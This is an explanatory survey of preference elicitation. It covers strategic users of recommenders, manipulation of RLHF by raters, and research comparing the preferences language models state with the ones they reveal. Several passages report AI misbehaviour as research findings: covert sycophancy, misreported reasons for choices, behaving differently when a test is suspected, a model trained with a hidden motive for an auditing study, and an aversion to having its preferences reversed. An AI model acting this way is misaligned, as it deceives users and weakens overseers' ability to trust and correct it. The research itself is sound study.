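A platform that recommends music or videos usually earns money from its users' attention, so its aims only partly match theirs. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks when users can still steer it towards what they want. In the model, a user decides deliberately whether to start a recommended item, but impulse determines how long she continues.

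Suppose a woman wants calm music while she works, but she is a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. She listens for 30 minutes when she starts the singer's music and 10 minutes when she starts calm music. A platform that maximises listening time will recommend the singer, unless she starts the singer's music less than a third as often as calm music.

She loses something by refusing, because she enjoys the singer a little. In a simplified version of the model, each recommendation of the singer is worth 1 to her if she accepts, each recommendation of calm music is worth 3, and the platform switches to calm music after four refusals. Over six recommendations she gets a total of 6 whether she accepts the singer or refuses, so refusing benefits her only if she looks more than six recommendations ahead. Shirali proves that each type of user has such a threshold. Users who don't look far enough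 ahead end up serving the platform's goal instead. The threshold can be high, and it also depends on other users, because they determine the platform's initial assumptions about a new user.

A signal that takes a little effort can lower the threshold considerably. Suppose the woman can press a button that has no other effect, that the effort lowers her utility by 0.5, and that one press convinces the platform. She can keep listening while she signals, so she gets 0.5 from the first recommendation and 3 from each later one. She is better off after only two recommendations. As with Spence's signals, the button works because people who really want to hear the singer have no reason to press it.

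Shirali cites studies by Haupt and colleagues and by Cen and colleagues as empirical support for the idea that people act strategically towards recommenders. According to Shirali, Haupt and colleagues show that users tend to exaggerate whatever distinguishes them from people with other tastes. A platform that treats such behaviour as a direct sign of their tastes will misjudge them. It would conclude from four refusals that the woman dislikes the singer, though she is a fan. But if it judges by how long she listens, it will conclude that she wants the singer while she works.

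### Choices and written prompts

People can give an AI agent written instructions, but they may not be able to put what they want into words. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether people convey their preferences better by describing them or by making choices. They asked 267 American adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, and then to write a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. The participants later made 13 similar choices, and the researchers checked how many of these the model Claude Opus 4.5 could predict. Participants had good reason to be honest, because their bonus could depend on a choice the agent made for them.

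| What the agent had | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 65% |
| A prompt that the person wrote | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote after seeing the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices themselves | 74% |

The gap between 71 and 74 per cent is statistically significant but modest. Still, an agent that saw only two well-chosen choices did about as well as one that had the prompt. The prompts Claude wrote did almost as well as the choices, which suggests that these preferences can be put into words but that people struggle to do so. People's own prompts were also much shorter, averaging 239 characters compared with 1,546 for Claude's.

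Choices had the largest advantage for people who often violated expected utility theory, for example by changing their preference between two lotteries when the chance of winning each fell by the same proportion. Ellis and Huang found no significant difference for people who never violated the theory. A person whose choices follow a simple rule can presumably describe that rule more easily.

Choices worked better for 46 per cent of participants, prompts for 28 per cent, and the rest did equally well with both. Participants were poor judges of which method suited them. When they had to pick one of the two agents, 56 per cent of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is not significantly better than guessing. The main results were similar with another model, GPT-5.4, but when a person's choices and prompt pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67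 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 49 per cent.

The experiment measures success by how well the agent predicts later choices, which may favour evidence from earlier choices. If a smoker wrote in her prompt that she wanted to quit but kept smoking, the prompt would count as a poor description of her preferences. This matters less for small lotteries, where people have little reason to regret their choices. Ellis and Huang suggest studying cases where what people say differs from what they do, and note that people's true preferences may be unclear in such cases.

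### When several people teach one robot

A robot that serves several people has to compromise between them, so each may gain by misleading it. Suppose a robot cooks for Xenia and Yusuf and chooses the dish with the highest total value.

| | Fish | Lamb | Pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Xenia | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Value to Yusuf | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Total if Xenia acts as if lamb were worth 0 | 10 | 6 | 9 |

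If both behave honestly, the robot cooks lamb. If Xenia pretends to dislike lamb, it cooks fish, which raises her payoff from 6 to 10 but lowers the true total from 12 to 10.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies the general form of this problem. Each person has a private reward function and demonstrates some behaviour to the robot, which then tries to maximise a combination of everyone's rewards, such as their sum. A person's payoff gives weight α to her own demonstration, because she enjoys or dislikes what she does while demonstrating, and weight 1 − α to the robot's later behaviour.

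When α is small, a demonstration is little more than a vote, and Gibbard's theorems on voting apply. Everyone can then have a dominant strategy only if one person decides what the robot does, the robot can do only two things, or the robot picks at random among rules of these two kinds.

Fickinger and colleagues also showed in a simulation how a demonstrator could manipulate a standard method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The method looks for a reward function that would lead the robot to visit each kind of place about as often as the demonstrators did on average. If the first demonstrator spent 10 steps on grass and the second wants the robot to spend 15 there, the second should spend 20 to bring the average to 15.

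The simulation used a five-by-six grid with three features, and two demonstrators who each showed the robot one path. The second demonstrator valued the first two features almost equally and the third not at all. When the first demonstrator valued only the first feature, their tastes overlapped, and the second did best by honestly following her own ideal path. When the first valued only the third feature, their tastes conflicted, and the second did better by following a different path. Two cases are too few to show how often manipulation would benefit a demonstrator.

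### Demonstrations that cost something

Unlike a false vote, a false demonstration requires you to do something you like less. Suppose three people take turns to choose dinner from dishes a, b and c. A robot then counts the dish each person chose most often as that person's vote and serves the winner once, breaking ties at random. Xenia, one of the three, values a, b and c at 10, 9 and 0. One of the others always chooses b, and the other always chooses c.

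If they just announced their favourites, Xenia would say b. Naming a would lead to a three-way tie, worth 6.33 to her on average, while naming b would get her a dish worth 9, so she gains 2.67 by lying. If they each get three turns to choose dinner, she has to choose b at least twice to make it her vote. She loses 2 by doing this, so she still gains overall by misleading the robot. With five turns, she has to choose b at least three times and loses 3, so she does better to choose her real favourite every time.

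Fickinger and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy when each person gets more than 2C/ε turns, provided that nobody's best option is worth as much as C and everyone's best option beats their next best by more than ε. For Xenia, 2C/ε is a little over 20. Five turns are enough to stop her lying, but the guarantee has to cover less favourable situations than hers. The guarantee also assumes that the robot acts only once. If the robot served the winning dish for the next 100 days, the lie would gain Xenia 267, and five turns would no longer stop her.

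Demonstrations somewhat limit manipulation even when there are too few of them to guarantee honesty. Fickinger and colleagues compare demonstrations with announcements in a setting with three people, three options, and as much time for demonstrating as for the robot's own action. They find that anyone who could gain by a false demonstration could also gain by a false announcement, and that in a ninth of all cases only the announcement could be manipulated.

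But people who always choose their favourite reveal nothing about how much they like the other options. The robot would learn that Xenia likes a best, but not that b is almost as good. However long it observed such people, it might never find the best compromise. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose that the robot carry out a person's choice only the first time she makes it. This gives her a reason to reveal her second and third choices too, though still not how much she prefers one to another.

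### Strategic raters

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, and training makes the language model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. The usual model of a rater is the Boltzmann model for two options. If one answer is worth 1 more to her than another, she picks it 73 per cent of the time, and if it is worth 10 more, she picks it almost every time. A method based on this model therefore estimates how strongly she prefers an answer from how consistently she chooses it, so she can exaggerate her preference by choosing more consistently than she otherwise would.

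Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single strategic rater can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad. The proof applies to a recent method that estimates each rater's reward function and maximises the average, with some allowance for uncertainty. In the proof, one rater who strongly disagrees with the others pretends to care about a feature that matters to nobody.

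Suppose nine raters each value short answers 1 point more than long ones, and a tenth values long answers 1 point more than short ones. Only the long answers contain emojis, which none of the raters care about. If everyone chooses honestly, the short answers win by 9 to 1. But the tenth rater can choose answers with emojis so consistently that the method infers emojis are worth 10 points to her. The long answers then win by 11 to 9, although nine of the ten raters prefer the short ones.

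Preventing all such manipulation can do just as much harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare. They do this by turning the training problem into an election and applying the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose each of ten raters has a favourite answer that is worth 1 to her and nothing to the others, while all ten value a compromise at 0.99. A method that follows one rater achieves an average of 0.1, even if it picks her at random. A method that considers only two answers, fixed in advance, may do even worse, because both might be useless to everyone.

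Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the worst case by adding assumptions. Their method estimates how much weight each rater puts on each feature, then takes the median for each feature separately. In the emoji example, nine raters put a weight of 0 on emojis and one puts 10, so the median is 0 and the exaggeration has no effect. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method considers a range of plausible medians and chooses the model that does best under the least favourable of them.

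A rater can still gain a little by lying, because errors in the estimates can shift the median. The limit on this gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons she makes, so four times as many comparisons halve it. Her comparisons also have to cover every way the model might behave, not only the best one, because a lie could push the model towards any of them. The guarantee fails if designers can't adjust each feature independently. For example, if more accurate answers had to be longer, a rater who wanted accuracy might gain by pretending to like long answers for their own sake.

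The median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If two raters put a weight of 1 on short answers and a third puts −5, the median is 1 but the average is −1. The proof that the method approaches the best possible welfare relies on the median being close to the average when there are many raters. As the number of raters grows, each one also has to make many more comparisons, or the method's estimation error increases.

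### Votes and payments

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proposes holding a separate vote on each question the model will face. Each question has two possible answers, and a person's reported preferences determine which answer she votes for, but not how much her vote counts. More votes for an answer can never make the model less likely to give it. Voting for the answer she prefers is then always best for her, provided that her total welfare is the sum of what she gets from each answer. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns choices among at least three options, and here each separate vote has only two.

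One such rule picks a person at random for each question and gives the answer she prefers. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that developers can usually reproduce the rule's average effect with a single model that answers at random with suitable probabilities. The rule can be very wasteful, since a large majority with a weak preference will usually beat a small minority with a strong one. The researchers prove that the loss relative to the best possible total has no upper limit. But the loss was limited when they applied the rule to data on people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, because the data did not contain such extreme conflicts.

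Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's comparisons without recording who made them, can be strategyproof. This requires that the training questions match the ones the model will face, and that raters always choose the answer they prefer, however slight the preference. The trained model then has the same average effect as picking a rater at random for each question. Under the Boltzmann model, however, an honest rater with a slight preference chooses her preferred answer only 73 per cent of the time, so she can pull the model further towards it by choosing it every time. Raters who already do this have no way to exaggerate.

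Payments can take the strength of people's preferences into account and still reward honesty. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, consider a grid operator that wants households to use less electricity at busy times. Households may not be able to put a price on a change of schedule, but they can say which of two changes they prefer. The operator estimates each household's costs from these comparisons, chooses the cheapest plan and makes VCG payments based on the estimates.

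For example, suppose the operator needs one household to do its laundry at night. This would cost the cheapest household 2.9 and the next cheapest 3. Under VCG the first household gets the job and is paid 3, the other household's cost, so its own answers don't affect the amount. But its honest answers might by chance produce an estimate of 3.1, and it would then lose the job and a profit of 0.1. It could avoid this by pretending night-time laundry costs it less. Landolt and colleagues prove that with high probability no household can gain more from lying than the error in the estimates allows, and this limit also halves when households answer four times as many questions.

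The operator has to know how consistently people choose. Skalse and Abate found that an error about this only rescales the estimate of one person's utility function, but the scale matters here because the operator adds up costs from different households and pays for them in money. If it assumes that a household is twice as consistent as it is, it will estimate a cost of 3 as 1.5.

The three proposals suit different situations.

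| Proposal | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Median of estimated weights | Features that designers can adjust independently, and many varied comparisons from each rater | Ignores strong preferences of a minority |
| A vote on each question | Known preferences, a good forecast of the questions, and people who judge each answer separately | No limit on the loss in the worst case |
| VCG payments | Money, and knowledge of how consistently people choose | Some incentive to lie remains until the estimates are accurate |

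Kleine Buening and colleagues mention several other payment schemes for RLHF, but consider payments impractical for many uses. They also describe a scheme by Hao and Duan that gives more weight over time to raters who prove accurate. Hao and Duan assume that raters want to influence the estimate of people's preferences, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues think raters care about what the trained model does.

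All three proposals assume that people's utilities are weighted sums of features the designers chose. Wojtowicz and colleagues accept that if these features leave out something people care about, the guarantees hold only for an approximation of their preferences. For instance, if the features describe only an answer's length and tone, even an honest rater who mainly wants true answers cannot report that preference.

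## What language models say they prefer and what they choose

When people compare a language model's answers, developers learn what those people prefer. Researchers can also ask the model which of two options it prefers, and infer the model's own utility function from its replies. They can ask it far more questions than a person would put up with.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

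In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models about 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot. They described two events at a time, asked which the model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question repeatedly, with the events in both orders, so a model that always answers "A" picks each event half the time and counts as indifferent.

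Models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the researchers assumed that the utility of each event varies around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that a model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose the parrot has an average utility of 1, a kayak has 0, and both have a variance of ½. The model then picks the parrot with probability Φ(1), or about 84 per cent. The researchers looked for the averages and variances that best matched all of a model's answers. A close match means that a single utility function summarises them well.

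The match was closer for larger models, whose answers were also more transitive. If a model chose at random between the options in each of the three pairs among x, y and z, its preferences would form a cycle (x over y, y over z and z over x, or the reverse) a quarter of the time. For the largest models, this happened less than 1 per cent of the time. The utilities that larger models gave to gambles were also closer to the expected utility of the outcomes.

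A fitted utility function can include preferences that the model denies. Mazeika and colleagues estimated how GPT-4o trades off lives in different countries by fitting a curve, a ln N + b, to its utilities for N lives in each country. In this fit, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States, although it may deny such preferences if asked outright. The ratio is very sensitive to the fit. If two countries have the same a but their b values differ by d, the exchange rate is e^(d/a). When a is 1, a difference of 2.3 gives a rate of 10 to 1, and a difference of 4.6 gives 100 to 1.

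### Why a hypothetical choice is not a revealed one

When a language model prints a letter to choose between outcomes, such as receiving a parrot, neither outcome happens. Its answers are therefore stated preferences, although they look like choices. People often answer differently when they have to pay. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting in a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This shows that answers to one kind of question predict answers to another, but the open questions had no real consequences either.

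The difference between what models say they prefer and what they choose matters most when their answers sound alarming. For example, larger models gave lower utilities to futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed. Mazeika and colleagues accept that this doesn't show current models actively resist such changes.

Describing a hypothetical choice more vividly does not make a model's answer a revealed preference. Gu and others earlier told a model that it controlled a runaway trolley and treated its answer as a revealed preference. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that the model had no good reason to think the choice was real. In their own study, models chose between tasks and then had to do the ones they picked.

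### Making models do what they choose

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten providers in three experiments. In each trial, a model wrote its choice on the first line and then started on the task.

| Experiment | What the model chose between | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A short and a double-length version of the same task | Models chose the short version more often when the task was tedious |
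| Questions | Two questions from different categories | Nearly all models liked "leisure" questions best |
| Jobs | Two work tasks from different sectors | Models preferred professional, scientific and technical work to real estate |

The researchers scored the options in the last two experiments with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann model for two options. They added a term α for any tendency to pick the first option. They report scores on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If the first option scores D points more than the second, the odds that a model picks it are 10^((D + α)/400).

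The tedious tasks were converting temperatures, sorting words and writing Roman numerals. The creative ones were writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. Wang and colleagues compared tasks that needed equally long answers, so a general dislike of long answers cannot explain the result. More capable models showed a larger difference between tedious and creative tasks. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never do, though the second correlation could be due to chance. A model might also choose the shorter list because it expects to make fewer mistakes, in which case its choice reflects a belief about its abilities as well as a preference.

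The second experiment used 180 real questions from Quora and 20 leisure questions. To create the leisure questions, the researchers first let models write about anything they liked. An AI annotator classed 84 per cent of the 400 resulting essays as contemplative, and the most common topics were memory and attention. Another language model then wrote questions that such essays might answer. Models usually chose these leisure questions over questions from real people, and liked requests for ethical judgements and product recommendations least. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite categories was typically over 600 points, enough for the favourite to be chosen 97 per cent of the time. But only the leisure questions were written by a language model, so models may have chosen them for their phrasing, or because the answers came most readily.

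Wang and colleagues also estimated how features of a question affected the models' choices. A question gained 204 points if it had high potential for a helpful answer and lost 120 if it carried a high risk of harm. It lost 310 points if an honest answer was likely to be unwelcome, so a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14 per cent of the time. They call this covert sycophancy, because the models avoid the question instead of flattering the person who asked it.

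All 20 models showed this aversion, but its cause is unclear. Each model judged for itself which questions had unwelcome answers, and the models disagreed moderately. A model that is reluctant to answer a question for some other reason may be more likely to label it uncomfortable. The researchers did not ask models whether they would avoid such questions, so the result does not by itself show a gap between what models say and what they do.

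In the jobs experiment, Wang and colleagues cut off the work after 300 tokens, or about 200 words, to save money. The models had not been told about this limit when they chose. Their preferences were less similar for jobs than for questions. The median rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.53 for jobs and 0.79 for question categories.

These choices are better evidence than answers about parrots because the model then does the task it chooses. But this gives the model a reason to choose carefully only if it cares which task it does, which the experiments were partly meant to test. Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean a disposition to choose, which avoids the question of whether a language model has a true utility function.

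### Models that pick the first option

Some models' choices depended heavily on the order of the options. In the jobs experiment, Llama 3.3 70B had an α of 964 points, so if it liked two tasks equally, the odds of it picking the first were 257 to one. Even if it preferred the second task by 600 points, it would pick the first 89 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second option, with an α of −639. Models that reason before answering had much smaller biases on average.

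The fitted scores correct for this, but a count of cycles does not. If the order of the options is random, a model that always picks the first one would produce as many cycles as a model that chooses at random. More capable models had fewer cycles in the questions experiment, with a correlation of −0.67. When Wang and colleagues left out the six models with the strongest position biases, the correlation weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. In the jobs experiment, the same step left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

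Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because choices that form a cycle are incoherent whatever the cause. This is reasonable for measuring how orderly a model's choices are. But a habit of picking the first option is not evidence of which tasks a model likes, so a model can lose that habit without developing more coherent preferences about tasks. There is better evidence that more capable models have stronger preferences, since the researchers measured strength after correcting for position. Strength correlated with capability at 0.51 in one experiment and 0.55 in the other.

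### Allowing a model not to choose

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answers models are allowed to give affect the gap between their stated and revealed preferences. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract. They then gave the models 3,000 hypothetical dilemmas in which these values conflicted, and ranked the values by which ones the models favoured. They call this second ranking revealed preferences, although the models did not have to act on their answers.

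In some versions, models could also answer that the two options were equal or that it depends. The table shows how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Comparing values | Resolving dilemmas | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varied widely, with about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May decline | Must choose | Higher for most models, with about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
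| May decline | May decline | Near zero or negative for many models |

When models could decline to compare values in the abstract, they did so at least 48 per cent of the time, and some nearly always did. Mahajan and colleagues left these answers out of the rankings. The remaining comparisons, on which the models presumably had firmer views, better predicted their choices in the dilemmas. So part of the original gap came from forcing models to answer questions on which they had no clear preference.

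The last row of the table is harder to interpret. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, so a model that declines to compare 95 per cent of them leaves only six comparisons, too few to rank 16 values. A correlation near zero may then reflect a lack of data rather than a conflict between what the model says and what it chooses. A model that answers "depends" may also have definite preferences. Someone could know when she would break a confidence to tell the truth and still be unable to say whether truthfulness matters more than privacy.

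Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking before it resolved the dilemmas. This rarely improved the agreement between the ranking and the model's choices, and it reduced the agreement for the Claude models. If the models' choices had differed from their stated values only because they failed to consider them, the reminder should have helped.

### Reported reasons and inferred ones

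A model can also misreport why it chose something. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models to choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software and to name the attribute that mattered most. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes. For drugs, these were efficacy, safety, durability and adherence (how well patients keep to the treatment). They estimated from a model's choices how much weight it gave each attribute, then tested whether these weights predicted its new choices.

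Suppose a model gives efficacy a weight of 1.5, safety 1, and the other two 0.5 each. Drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy, two levels better on safety and two levels worse on adherence. The contributions are 1.5, 2 and −1, which add up to 2.5, so the model should choose A about 92 per cent of the time. Safety contributes most, so the researchers would call it the driver of the choice. If the model names efficacy, its report doesn't match that driver.

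Across four families of models, the estimated weights predicted 80.4 per cent of new choices, but the driver matched the reason the model gave only 61.0 per cent of the time. The second figure understates the accuracy of the models' reports because it includes cases where the weights predicted the wrong choice. In those cases the driver favours the option the model rejected, so the model is unlikely to give it as the reason. If the model never does, the driver matches the stated reason in about 76 per cent of the cases where the weights predict the choice correctly.

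Many of the remaining mismatches occurred when the two largest contributions were close, as in the drug example. Freedman and Toni sorted the choices by the gap between them. The reported reason differed from the driver in 42 per cent of the quarter of choices with the smallest gaps, but in only 11 per cent of the quarter with the largest.

The researchers tested which was right in 314 cases where the two differed, by hiding one attribute at a time. Hiding the driver changed the model's choice 59 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the attribute the model had named. This is good evidence that the weights, though inferred only from choices, were often a better guide to what affected a decision than the model's own account. However, the models were not naming attributes at random. When the researchers replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the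 packaging, the models named it in at most 0.3 per cent of cases.

### Three readings of a gap

Suppose a model says it is equally willing to tell a man his business plan is bad and to explain photosynthesis, but picks photosynthesis 86 times out of 100 when it has to choose between them. The model may be misrepresenting a real preference, it may have no stable preference to report, or the researchers' method of measurement may have produced the gap. Different results would support each explanation.

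| Reading | What would favour it |
|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | The model keeps avoiding the business plan in other wordings, orders and tasks, but goes on saying that it doesn't mind. |
| No stable preference | Its choice changes with the wording or the order, or it stops choosing when it can decline, and its past choices do not predict new ones. |
| Artefact of measurement | The gap disappears when researchers describe the same two questions and permit the same answers in both tests. |

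A model that misrepresents itself may be mistaken or lying. If the model admits its reluctance to a researcher but denies it to the man with the business plan, it is more likely to be misleading him than mistaken about itself. None of these studies varied the audience in this way. In the drug experiment, models had no obvious reason to name efficacy when safety had mattered more, so the mismatches there look like errors, and are evidence that models have limited knowledge of what drives their choices rather than that they conceal it.

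The drug experiment is also evidence that models have some stable preferences, since weights estimated from some choices predicted others. But it covers a narrow kind of decision, and Freedman and Toni found that repeated answers to the same problem often differed. According to Wang and colleagues, Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect. A person who strongly wants something will usually make some effort to get it, so this result suggests that at least some measured preferences are too weak, or too tied to the setting where they were measured, to motivate a model elsewhere.

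The way preferences were measured explains part of the gap between what models say and what they choose in both *Mind the Gap* and the drug experiment, so it is the first explanation to rule out. This takes little more than repeating the test with different permitted answers and with the options in both orders. The rest of the gap may have different causes for different preferences. Models seem to favour some kinds of task over others fairly consistently, but often seem to have no ranking of abstract values to report.

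Models can also behave differently when they believe they are being tested. Wang and colleagues think this is less of a problem for their experiments, because it is rarely obvious which task a tester would want a model to pick. That argument is persuasive for Roman numerals and real estate, but weaker for the models' strong aversion to obscene questions, since a model could easily guess that a tester would approve of avoiding them.

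### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can examine a language model's internal activity far more closely than a person's. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple programs, called probes, to predict a model's utility for an event from the numbers the model computes while reading the event's description. For larger models, the probes were almost as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the model's answers. The model's internal activity therefore contains information about how it will rank events. But the probes learned from the model's stated preferences, so if a model consistently misreported what it preferred, a probe would learn to predict the misreport.

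Translating a model's internal activity into words does not depend on the model's answers in the same way. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that uses two extra copies of a model. The first copy turns a set of internal numbers, called an activation, into a short text. The second tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the text has to carry information about the activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that the texts became more informative as training went on, even though nothing in the training explicitly rewards them for being faithful or easy to understand.

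Such texts can reveal beliefs that a model does not express. In one coding test, they showed signs 16 per cent of the time that Claude suspected it was being tested, although it never said so. In real conversations, the figure was below 1 per cent. Researchers can treat the choices a model made while suspicious as weaker evidence of what it would do when it does not suspect a test.

The method can sometimes uncover motives too. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An auditor then tried to find the motivation without seeing the training data. The auditor succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the translated texts, compared with less than 3 per cent without them. Even with the texts, the auditor usually failed, although the model's behaviour was conspicuously strange.

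The translations can also be wrong. In one case, a translation referred to a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the passage. Anyone can catch such an error by reading the passage, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to check. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many translations and tries to confirm them by other methods. Translation also takes too much computation to apply to every word of a long transcript, because it generates hundreds of tokens for each activation.

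This kind of evidence is becoming more important as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out how. He says this is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand neural networks fully and towards work that can help with safety within 18 months. He also writes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

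Translations of the activity inside the model that avoids the business plan might repeatedly mention that the man will be upset, which would support the idea that the model has a preference it does not report. But the thought might accompany the choice without causing it, or the translation might describe a wish when the activity plays some other role. Armstrong and Mindermann's point about the poker player applies here, because a label such as "wants to please him" is trustworthy only if the activity it describes does what a want would do. Researchers could test this by suppressing that activity and offering the choice again, much as Freedman and Toni hid one attribute of a drug at a time. If the model then chose the business plan as often as photosynthesis, and otherwise behaved as before, they would have good evidence that a wish to avoid upsetting the man had caused its original choice.
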